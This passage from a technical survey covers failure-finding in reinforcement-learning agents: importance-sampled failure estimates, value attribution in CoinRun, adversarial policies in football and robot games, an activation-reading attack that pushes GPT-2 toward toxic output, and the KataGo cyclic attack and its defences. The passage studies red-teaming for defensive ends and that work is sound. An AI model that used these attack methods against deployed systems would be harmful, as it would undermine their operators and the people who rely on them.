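The driving agents failed in about one in five of the chosen trials, but this is obviously not their failure rate on ordinary tracks. *Importance sampling* corrects for the choice. The tester draws conditions from a distribution $q(x)$ that favours difficult ones, instead of the natural distribution $p(x)$, and gives each failure a weight to compensate:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

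where $c_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. A good $q$ also keeps the variance low. The variance depends on $\int p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)\,dx$, which is smallest when

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The tester draws a condition at random and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Rejected conditions take almost no compute because the agent never runs on them.

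Suppose the delivery robot carries a light load on 99 per cent of its trips and fails on one in a million of those trips. On the other 1 per cent, the load is top-heavy and the robot fails on one in a hundred. Its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000 trips. The tester has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 random trips.

With a perfect predictor, the tester keeps light-load trips with probability 0.001 and top-heavy ones with probability 0.1. Half the kept trips have top-heavy loads, so 2,000 kept trips should include about 1,000 top-heavy ones and ten failures. Top-heavy loads are 50 times as common among the kept trips as in real life, so each failure has a weight of 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which is correct.

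Uesato and colleagues measured how many trials each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. On the driving task, random testing needed 11,000 trials and the guided method 750, a 14-fold reduction. On the humanoid task, random testing needed 510,000 and the guided method 15,000, a 34-fold reduction. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

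They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not a safe default either.

So far the tester has used the predictor only to choose how each trial starts. If chance events during the trial, such as gusts of wind, also matter, a tester with a simulator can choose those too. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the best rule for picking a disturbance. Let $h$ be the probability of eventual failure from a given state. If a disturbance changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, the tester should multiply its natural probability by $h(s')/h(s)$, the factor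 by which it changes the risk. If a gust normally comes one time in ten and raises $h$ from 1 to 5 per cent, the tester should simulate it half the time. With exact values of $h$, every simulated run would end in failure, and its weight would equal the true failure rate. Nobody has exact values, so Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) learn an approximate rule of this type in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. On four test systems, it gave more accurate estimates than random testing or the other importance-sampling methods they tried.

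### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

All of the savings from training records depend on the assumption that the finished agent fails in situations like those that defeated its earlier versions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provide data for a direct check. They took situations from the training records of three agents and ran the finished agents on them again. The agents parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a simulated car along a road. Their counts imply roughly these failure rates for the finished agents:

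| Task | Where an earlier version failed | Where an earlier version succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.4% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

An earlier version's failure in a situation therefore strongly predicts that the finished agent will fail there too. The finished agent was about ten times as likely to fail in such situations on two tasks, and the ratio was far higher on parking. But earlier versions handled many more situations than they failed in, and on the humanoid task the situations they handled accounted for more than half of the finished agent's failures. Part of the mismatch between earlier and later failures is probably luck, because Xu and colleagues ran each situation only once and the outcome can vary between runs.

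Other evidence is less favourable. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) followed a language-model agent through training and found that its most common kinds of failure changed between early and late versions. The change was large on web shopping and search tasks, but some errors persisted in two more complex environments. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compared two robot-control policies working under the same language-model agent. Both failed on 164 of 510 episodes, close to the 168 expected if their failures within each task were independent. The same tasks were hard for both policies, but knowing that one had failed in a particular scene barely helped predict whether the other would. This comparison tests the assumption only indirectly, because the policies were separate rather than a weak and a strong version of the same one.

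A poor predictor can still help a search for failures, because the tester runs the agent on every proposed situation and false alarms only waste time. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) used weak predictors. On held-out parking records, only 24 per cent of predicted failures were real, and the predictor caught 17 per cent of the failures. Yet the paper's search, which repeatedly alters a situation to raise its predicted risk, found 50 per cent more failures over three tasks than picking the riskiest of many random situations. Xu and colleagues object that such counts can include repeats of failures already in the training records. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the agent is safe, as with the delivery robot on the wet floor.

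The estimate of the failure rate is affected more. Suppose another 1 per cent of the delivery robot's trips pass a glass door. Earlier versions detected the door, but the finished robot hits it once in a hundred trips, so the true failure rate is now 0.0002. The predictor treats these trips like any other light-load trip, so only about ten of the 2,000 kept trips pass the door, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot hits it on none of them. In that case the tester reports a rate of 0.0001, half the true one, supported by ten observed failures. If the robot does hit the door once, that failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 0.0011, more than five times the true rate.

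The estimate is still right on average, but that doesn't make a single test run reliable. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves more generally that when sampling misses an important region of failures, the estimate tends to be too low while the apparent error stays small.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and trusting the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help much with the glass door, because 2,000 random trips would have only an 18 per cent chance of exposing it. They also note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and their humanoid predictor raises its estimate for poses unlike any in its records. Both tendencies make the test less likely to neglect a dangerous situation, but they wouldn't reliably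 expose a weakness that never hurt the agent's results in training, like that of the Go programs that were confident of winning while they were losing.

### Recent tests of driving systems and robots

Xu and colleagues' own predictor is a world model trained on step-by-step records of the agent's training. Given a new situation, it predicts how the episode would unfold and estimates whether it would end in failure. With 50 real runs per search, the best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 on the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one each in parking and driving, and at most four on the humanoid.

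When a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines known failures, used this predictor on the driving task, 33 of its roughly 37 failures per run were exact repeats from the training records. Accuracy was a drawback here, because the predictor forecast danger so confidently around a known bad road that the search stayed there. Picking the riskiest of 3,000 new roads worked much better. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses the same problem by making variety a second goal of the search.

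These agents were research models, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the tester added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. An adversary trained with an actor-critic method, whose critic learns which noise leads towards a collision, caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A second method, which learns to generate increasingly dangerous noise, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Both methods first needed at least 1,000 training runs.

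The adversary looks far better on these numbers, but its collisions mostly followed a single pattern and required noise that was much less likely to occur. The second method found more varied and realistic failures, although in four of its nine collisions the truck could no longer have braked in time. Neither percentage is a crash rate, because neither is corrected for how the noise was chosen. More generally, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some studies for reporting failure rates without showing that they reflect real-world outcomes.

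Developers can also learn from a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, instead of earlier versions of the agent. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, warn that failures in the stand-in often don't carry over to the real system. Their method trains a predictor on a small number of tests of the real system and adjusts it with results from the stand-in. The adjustment is large only where the two systems agree, and is close to zero elsewhere.

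In a test of computer vision for driving, the correlation was about 0.5, and the adjustment raised the share of failures the predictor detected from 18 to 49 per cent. In a motion-planning test, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the stand-in added little. In a test with 30 trials of a four-legged robot, about a fifth of the method's trials exposed severe failures, while a rival method exposed none, though this comparison is based on only two repetitions.

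### Tracing a value estimate back to the image

A failed test shows where an agent fails but not why. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) used an agent's value function, $V$, to find out what the agent was seeing. The agent played CoinRun, a game where it must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, so $V$ is roughly the agent's estimated chance of completing the level. One network produces both $V$ and the choice of action, so they share the early processing of the image.

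The method, called *attribution*, divides $V$ among the parts of the image. Let $A(x)$ be the activity in a hidden layer when the network sees image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the calculation, so that $V(x)=F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. The calculation turns the layer's activity up gradually from zero and records how much each element contributes to the change in $V$. The contributions add up to $V(x)-F(0)$. If $V$ is 0.75 for an image and 0.60 with the layer silent, for example, the coin might contribute +0.25 and a buzzsaw −0.10.

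To find mistakes, Hilton and colleagues searched recorded games for moments with an unusually high or low advantage, when the game went much better or worse than the critic predicted. At one such moment, $V$ dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single frame. Attribution showed that the network had mistaken the agent, crouching and grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. At another, $V$ rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin.

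Both mistakes were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the failures that Hilton and colleagues examined had other causes. In one, the agent, which has no memory, jumped into a buzzsaw that a moving enemy had hidden from view.

To check that attribution had found features the agent used, the researchers edited the network to remove the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while the rate of other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised the figure to 32 per cent, so the network must also have had other ways to detect them.

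The method requires white-box access and can find mistakes only in recorded situations. It also worked poorly on agents trained on just 100 levels. Their value estimates seemed to follow a memorised countdown to the end of the level, and attribution highlighted irrelevant background objects. Those agents completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, so attribution was least informative for the agents that failed most often.

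## A football adversary that reads its opponent's value estimates

In a two-player game, an attacker who controls one player can train it to do whatever makes the other fail, without falsifying a sensor or moving a car. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that this works even if the attacker sees nothing inside the agent under attack, the *target*. Later studies examined how much faster or better an adversary learns if it can also see the target's value estimates, action probabilities or activations.

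### Adversaries with no inside access

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. The robots had stopped learning, so the attacker could treat each one as part of the environment and train against it with PPO. Training the attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores and 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the target.

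In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversary won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary won by influencing what the runner observed. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games, although hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner do worse. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first by tripping the runner up.

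Attackers can therefore find serious weaknesses without inside access, at least where simulating games takes little compute. Inside access could still reduce the number of games they need, or lead them to strategies that trial and error would miss.

### A shortcut to the adversary's own value

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of an adversary with policy $\pi_A$ is minus the target's value against that policy:

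$$V_A(s)=-V_T^{\pi_A}(s).$$

At the start of training, the adversary's critic has not yet learned anything about the game. Suppose the adversary makes a good forward pass that earns no reward by itself. Its critic gives about the same value before and after the pass, so the one-step estimate of the pass's advantage is close to zero. But if the target's value estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the adversary's value should rise from −0.5 to −0.1. If we ignore the discount, the pass has an advantage of +0.4, and the adversary can learn from it without waiting for a goal.

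The target's critic, though, estimates $V_T^{\pi_0}$, where $\pi_0$ stands for the opponents it learned from, and the adversary plays differently from them. An error that is the same in every state does little harm, because the advantage depends on the difference between two states' values. Errors about which states are dangerous do more harm. The runner's critic would probably give a high value to states where the blocker is lying on the ground, since a normal blocker in that position has nearly lost. An adversary that relied on this estimate would learn to stay on its feet and miss the winning strategy.

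### The four football adversaries

Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022) tested adversaries with access to their target's internals in Google Research Football, a simulated game with eleven players a side. Their paper is titled *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and a later version is titled *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. Each agent controls a whole team, sees the positions of the players and the ball as an image, and chooses among 19 actions. It receives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch it advances the ball. The rewards for goals cancel out between the teams, but the rewards for advancing the ball may not, so the game is only approximately zero-sum.

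The experimenters trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each. The targets spent the first half playing against a simple rule-based program and the second half against another learned agent. In the second half, training also penalised random play to make the targets more predictable. The experimenters then froze the targets and trained four kinds of adversary against them from scratch, again for 50 million steps.

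| Adversary | Information from inside the target at each step | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | None | – |
| Action and value | The probabilities of the 19 actions and the value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Activations | The activity of the target's last hidden layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the extra information made no difference. All three adversaries with inside access learned faster than the control and were still ahead at the end. The two that saw activations did best, and after 5 million steps they had reached the level the control reached after 50 million. The p-values show how strong the evidence is for each advantage over the control, but they do not measure the size of the advantage or compare the three adversaries with one another.

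These adversaries received the information as extra inputs and did not use the target's gradients. The inputs entered their network at the first fully connected layer and again at the last. The second connection makes the value estimate easy for the adversary's critic to use, since the critic only has to learn a weight close to −1 for that input.

The adversary's policy also uses these inputs, so it needs them in every game, even after training. An attacker with a copy of the target could get them by running the copy alongside the game. The target's developers can always do this, so Casper and colleagues expect the method to help developers more than attackers.

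### Which information helped?

The experiment shows that inside information helped the adversary, but not how much the value estimate contributed. The action-and-value adversary received 20 extra numbers. One was the value estimate, and the other 19 were the target's action probabilities, which would help an adversary anticipate the target's next move even without the value estimate. Separating the two effects would have required one adversary that saw only the value estimate and another that saw only the action probabilities.

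The results with activations don't show whether the value estimates help the adversary, because the target computes both its value estimate and its action probabilities from its last hidden layer. An adversary that sees this layer has the information behind both, which may explain why the full adversary did no better than the one that saw only activations.

Activations may also help for a reason largely unrelated to the target's weaknesses. The target had spent 50 million steps learning to turn an image of the pitch into a useful description of the game, and an adversary starting from scratch could reuse that description. Giving an adversary the activations of a different trained agent would have tested this explanation, but none of the four adversaries received them. Casper and colleagues also count a policy as adversarial if it is good at making the target fail, so some of the faster learning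 may have been about football in general.

### Studies that separate actions from values

No later study appears to have repeated the football experiment with the value estimate alone. Several studies of black-box attacks come closer to separating the two kinds of information, because the attackers had to build substitutes for what they couldn't see.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained an adversary to maximise $V_A-V_T$, its own value minus the target's. The attacker learned both values with its own networks and needed to see only each side's rewards. In a zero-sum game, $V_T=-V_A$, so the objective is $2V_A$ and the best strategy is unchanged. In the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, however, an agent can collect many intermediate rewards without hurting its opponent. There, the method won 98 per cent of games, compared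 with 31 per cent for the method of Gleave and colleagues. The target's value therefore adds most to the attacker's objective in games where $V_A\approx-V_T$ does not hold. In football, which is close to zero-sum, its main possible benefit is faster learning.

In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) gave the adversary information only about the target's actions. They trained a second network to imitate the target and passed that network's prediction of the target's next action to the adversary.

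Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, used value information instead. Their attacker fits a network to the target's value and takes the activity of its second-to-last layer, $\phi(s)$, as a description of the state. This goes into two further networks, a random one, $g$, that never changes and another, $\hat g$, that learns to predict the output of $g$. The adversary earns a bonus of

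$$\lVert \hat g(\phi(s))-g(\phi(s))\rVert^2.$$

The prediction is poor in states unlike those the adversary has visited, so the bonus encourages it to explore. In the comparison version, the two networks received the raw observation instead of $\phi(s)$.

Both studies built on Guo and colleagues' method and had four games in common. The table gives the adversary's win rate as a percentage, first without the extra information and then with it.

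| Game | Predicted actions, Bui and colleagues | Value features, Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80 → 85 | 79 → 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 68 → 58 | 71 → 76 |
| Sumo Humans | 36 → 73 | 44 → 46 |
| Sumo Ants | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 |
| Run to Goal Ants | Not tested | 10 → 27 |
| StarCraft II | Not tested | 96 → 96 |

The predicted actions made a large difference in Sumo Humans, where two robots try to knock each other down. The adversary still won 69 per cent of games when Bui and colleagues removed the target from its observations and left it only the predictions. In You Shall Not Pass, a game between a runner and a blocker, the predictions made the adversary worse. A second version of the imitator, which also learned to play well against the adversary, brought the win rate back to 67 per cent. Win rates in Sumo Ants are a poor measure of either method, because a player can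 force a draw by jumping out of the arena before any contact.

The value features had smaller effects, except in Run to Goal Ants, a race between two four-legged robots. Gong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.8 percentage points, which matches the average over the five robot games. The average over all six games is 4.8 points, and more than half of that comes from Run to Goal Ants. They played 100 rounds per evaluation, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

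Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the target's value estimates. Both versions already used an estimate of the target's value in their objective, and they differed only in the features that guided exploration. Features from the adversary's own critic might have worked just as well, since in a nearly zero-sum game the two critics estimate almost the same thing with opposite signs.

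These results make it plausible that the action probabilities accounted for much of the action-and-value adversary's advantage in football. They also suggest that hiding the target's critic would give limited protection, as with the robots attacked through a newly trained critic. *VCAT* (2024) applies the approach of Gong and colleagues to self-driving cars, and its attacker has to estimate even the target's reward. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) also assumes that the attacker can't see the target's training rewards, and its attack uses only whether the target completes its task.

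### A language model and a running robot

Casper and colleagues also tested inside access on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The adversary tried to alter the model's internal activity so that it produced text a separate classifier would score as toxic. One version of the adversary could first read some of the model's activations, while the control could not. Both could change the model's internals, so even the control had far more access than an ordinary user.

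With nine training runs of each kind, the adversaries that read activations clearly outperformed the others after 90,000 steps (p = 0.00193), but by 150,000 steps the two groups performed about equally well. Reading activations sped up training somewhat but did not make the final attack stronger. GPT-2 has no critic, so this experiment provides no evidence about value estimates.

If informed adversaries find weaknesses faster, training against them might produce more robust agents. Casper and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot trained in alternation with three adversaries that disturbed its actions. The informed adversaries received its activations and intended actions, but again not its value estimate. They trained 50 robots with each method, kept the best 25, and tested them under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Robots trained against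 informed adversaries coped better than those trained without any adversary (p = 0.036), but no better than those trained against ordinary adversaries.

The first version of the paper, which used a different training algorithm, reported more favorable results. On HalfCheetah, the average reward under altered conditions was 1019 with informed adversaries and 914 with ordinary ones. On the one-legged Hopper, it was 716 with informed adversaries and 645 with ordinary ones. Only the Hopper difference was statistically significant (p = 0.009, compared with 0.111 for HalfCheetah).

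The results on robots may be weaker because HalfCheetah's observations are a short list of positions and speeds, so the target has no image processing for an adversary to reuse. It may also matter that the robot keeps learning during this kind of training, which changes what its activations mean while the adversary is still learning to use them.

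## Go programs that are confident of winning while losing

The football adversaries could benefit from their target's value estimate only to the extent that it reflected real danger. In Go, a much stronger program's estimate failed to reflect that danger. KataGo plays far above human level, but Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in almost every game, usually while KataGo's estimate showed a near-certain win.

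Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo learns from games it plays against itself. Its value head, which estimates the chance of winning, learns to predict who won, and its policy head, which proposes moves, learns to imitate the moves that KataGo chose after searching.

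The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and each addition is a *visit*. When it is KataGo's turn in position $x$, the search follows the move to whichever next position $c$ has the highest

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all the positions examined from $c$ onwards, $\pi(c\mid x)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $S$ is the number of positions examined from a given point. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the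 move it has examined most.

The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a weak professional without search, and they estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. But the search relies solely on the value head to evaluate any line of play that doesn't reach the end of the game.

### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary started as a small, randomly initialised network and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. At first it would have lost every game to the finished program, so it trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. KataGo was then gradually allowed more search. The early versions were available because KataGo's developers publish its entire training history.

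The adversary also searches ahead. On its own turns it uses its own policy and value heads, but on KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network on the imagined position and draws a move from KataGo's policy head. The attack therefore uses KataGo's move predictions but not its value estimates. A slower variant predicts each reply by rerunning KataGo's whole search, which involves KataGo's value head indirectly, but the adversary still evaluates positions with its own value head. The main results come from the faster version.

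Wang and colleagues do not report an adversary trained without these queries, so nobody can tell from their results how much they helped. They suggest that an attacker could instead train a network to imitate KataGo's moves, but expect this to take a very large number of games.

The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while behind under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost every game. They trained a second adversary against the defended program, and it learned a different strategy, the *cyclic attack*. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

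| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended against early passing | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended against early passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move throughout.

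Training the cyclic adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, revised KataGo's total upwards, which lowers the share to about 10 per cent. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with roughly half as much compute, won 94 per cent of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

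The adversary was still weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. It chose its moves assuming that people would reply as KataGo does, which may have made it play somewhat worse against them.

### A 99 per cent chance of winning

In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

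An expert on the team analysed one such game. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before the tenth move. The adversary then built a small group that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo could have saved them until move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

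A value function is supposed to measure how well the agent's own policy will do. Before move 189, KataGo's estimate of 99 per cent was too high by that standard because its policy was about to make a losing mistake, although the estimate would have been reasonable for a player who replied correctly from then on. After move 189, the estimate was wrong even for a perfect player.

In 250 games against the passing attack, KataGo's value head always gave KataGo at least a 99.5 per cent chance of winning after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of the games. On average, the value head predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's value head, which had trained on such games, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 per cent of the time, and it won 98.8 per cent. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately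 if it has trained on enough of them.

Rings of stones rarely arise in KataGo's games against itself. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information from stone to stone and does not detect when it has gone all the way around, so it counts the same empty points repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by comparing almost identical positions with and without a complete ring. Breaking the ring by changing a single stone could alter KataGo's evaluation dramatically, even though it hardly affected the game. The change also had a strong effect on a few parts of one layer of the network. These results show that the ring itself causes the error, but not that double counting is the mechanism.

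### Why the value estimate would have been a poor guide

Suppose an attacker had looked for KataGo's weaknesses by trying to lower its value estimate. An ordinary good move might reduce the estimate from 70 to 65 per cent, while a move that helps to surround KataGo's ring of stones would leave it at 99 per cent. The attacker would therefore prefer the ordinary good move and gradually learn to play better Go, but KataGo is almost unbeatable in ordinary play.

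The opening moves of the cyclic attack would look even worse to a football-style adversary that took minus KataGo's value as its own, because they give up territory and raise KataGo's estimate. Such an adversary would learn to avoid the winning strategy from the start. This is an inference from the estimates Wang and colleagues recorded, since they did not test one. In some games the estimate also swung wildly before the end, which might give the adversary a clue, but only after it had set most of the trap.

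The actual adversary avoided the problem by learning from the results of finished games. It had its own value head, whose estimates changed more slowly and were less confident than KataGo's. A failure predictor trained on KataGo's games against itself would probably have missed the weakness too, because those games contain few rings.

KataGo's value head is more useful once someone has found a loss. A developer can look for games that KataGo lost despite a high estimated chance of winning, then work back to the last move that would have saved it. The team's expert did much the same by hand to check whether more search would help.

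### What more search corrects

Search helps when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because KataGo's value head scores positions after the capture near zero. Suppose KataGo can give up some territory to save its ring, which leaves an estimated 98.5 per cent chance of winning, or play elsewhere, which the value head scores at 99 per cent. If the ring has been captured in one in 1,000 of the positions examined after playing elsewhere, the average falls only to 98.9 per cent and KataGo still makes the mistake. At one in 100, the average falls to 98.0 per cent and KataGo saves the ring. Once the search has found the capture, it examines that line more often, because it looks for the opponent's best replies.

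The expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. The researchers then gave it more search:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The fully trained adversary set its traps further in advance. In samples of 25 games, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand against the earlier adversary, and 8.4 moves beforehand when the final adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions it had misplayed with 1 million, it chose a losing move in all five.

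More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but an adversary that trains against a searching opponent can learn to create threats that the search does not reach. The value head guides which moves the search explores and scores the resulting positions, so if the value head gives a losing line a 99 per cent chance of winning, the search will tend to explore few alternatives.

### From an open program to a closed one

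Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. The win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

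The attack transferred much better when a person carried it out. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. In games without a handicap, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

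Other players have since used cyclic attacks against more programs, including FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is not public. Keeping a system's weights secret therefore gives little protection against a weakness it shares with a public system. An attacker can find the weakness in the public system, where experiments are easy to run, and use it against the closed one without seeing its weights, its scores or many of its games.

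How far this applies outside Go depends on how similar the systems are. Leading Go programs use similar training methods, so they are likely to have similar gaps. But even between versions of KataGo, specific attacks often failed to transfer. The passing adversary, for example, became so specialised that its win rate against an older version fell to about 22 per cent. The general idea of capturing a ring transferred better than the adversary's exact method, and a human expert could adapt the idea to each opponent.

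### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (at first 0.08 per cent) from positions with rings. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won only 5.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

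Tseng and colleagues tested whether longer or different training would do better. They attacked later versions of KataGo and two programs of their own, again with gray-box access. For each program, the table shows the win rate of the best cyclic adversary they trained against it.

| Target | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's total training compute, relative to the target's |
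|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Not given | 78% | 467% |

The December 2023 version also lost 91 per cent of games at 512 visits to an adversary using a new strategy, the *gift attack*. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The developers added examples of the gift and cyclic attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the gift adversary won none of 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent.

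Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary further against the May 2024 version of KataGo. This training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used for KataGo, and produced the 75 per cent win rate in the table. The adversary targeted a larger, more elongated ring. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings of other shapes, which a person would find equally easy to handle.

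Their second defence alternated between training KataGo to beat the current adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it could search a little, but the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with only 5 per cent of the target's compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence helped somewhat. The defended KataGo was also weaker in ordinary play, where the original beat it in 66 per cent of games. Training the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as training KataGo against them, so exposing a program to many different attacks takes a lot of compute.

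For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If local processing caused the error, this should have removed it. But the original adversary still won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 per cent at 65,536. The 467 per cent in the table overstates the compute needed to adapt the attack, because most of that compute had gone into the original adversary. The retraining took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

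The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely root cause, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is training through self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side gains by building or attacking rings, and the value head gets few chances to learn that rings can be captured.

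### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

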